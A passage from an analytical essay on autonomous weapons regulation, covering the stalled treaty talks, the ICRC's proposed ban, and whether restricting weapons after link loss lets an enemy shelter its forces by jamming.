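More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing The Guardian. Russia obstructed stronger limits, and the United States opposed binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors prevented an agreement.

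The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A weapon that becomes unpredictable only when it loses its link would be hard to classify under such a ban. The experts could address this by requiring states to test every mode a weapon can enter, including its lost-link mode.

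### Whether abort rules would create a sanctuary

The main military objection to restricting weapons after link loss is that an enemy could protect its forces simply by jamming. This objection is strongest against a rule that makes every weapon abort. A ban on selecting new targets would still let a munition finish attacking a target that someone chose before the munition entered the jammed area.

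How much jamming protects the enemy depends on how long the operator's approval lasts. Suppose a jammer blocks all contact within 10 kilometers, and a munition enters that area at 100 meters per second just after its operator approves a target. If the approval lasts 30 seconds, the munition can get only 3 kilometers inside, which leaves 49% of the jammed area out of reach. At 60 seconds this falls to 16%, and at 100 seconds the whole area is within reach.

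Longer approvals are riskier if the target can move. In the earlier truck example, after 100 seconds there would be a 27% chance that a similar truck was somewhere the chosen one could have driven. Reviewers could allow much more time for fixed targets, such as a parked launcher or a bridge, as long as the danger to bystanders stays acceptable.

A jammer also reveals its position by transmitting. If operators locate a particular jammer before launch, they can select it as a target, and a munition that homes in on its signal needs no link to them. Switching the jammer off might save it, but would also let other weapons regain contact. An enemy with several jammers could avoid this tradeoff by running them in turn.

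Burak Oktenli replies that a jammed weapon can keep its nonlethal functions. For example, a drone could enter the jammed area, photograph what is there and fly out to report, so that an operator could choose targets for the next munition. At 50 meters per second, the drone would need 200 seconds to fly out from the center. A photograph that old may be good enough for attacking a bridge but much less useful against a truck. His reply is therefore strong for fixed targets but weaker for mobile ones, which an enemy would probably take more trouble to protect.

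The 2023 directive allows for the objection. It explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets". The 2012 version had no such explanation. A reviewer who accepts some risk for military reasons still has to decide how much is acceptable, and the directive gives no number.

The answer could also vary by place. Reviewers might let a weapon select warships as new targets far out at sea, where civilian traffic is sparse, but not trucks near a town. The weapon could follow such a rule only if it could determine its position accurately, so testers would need to place it near the coast, feed it a false position far out at sea, and check whether it detects the error before it selects a target.
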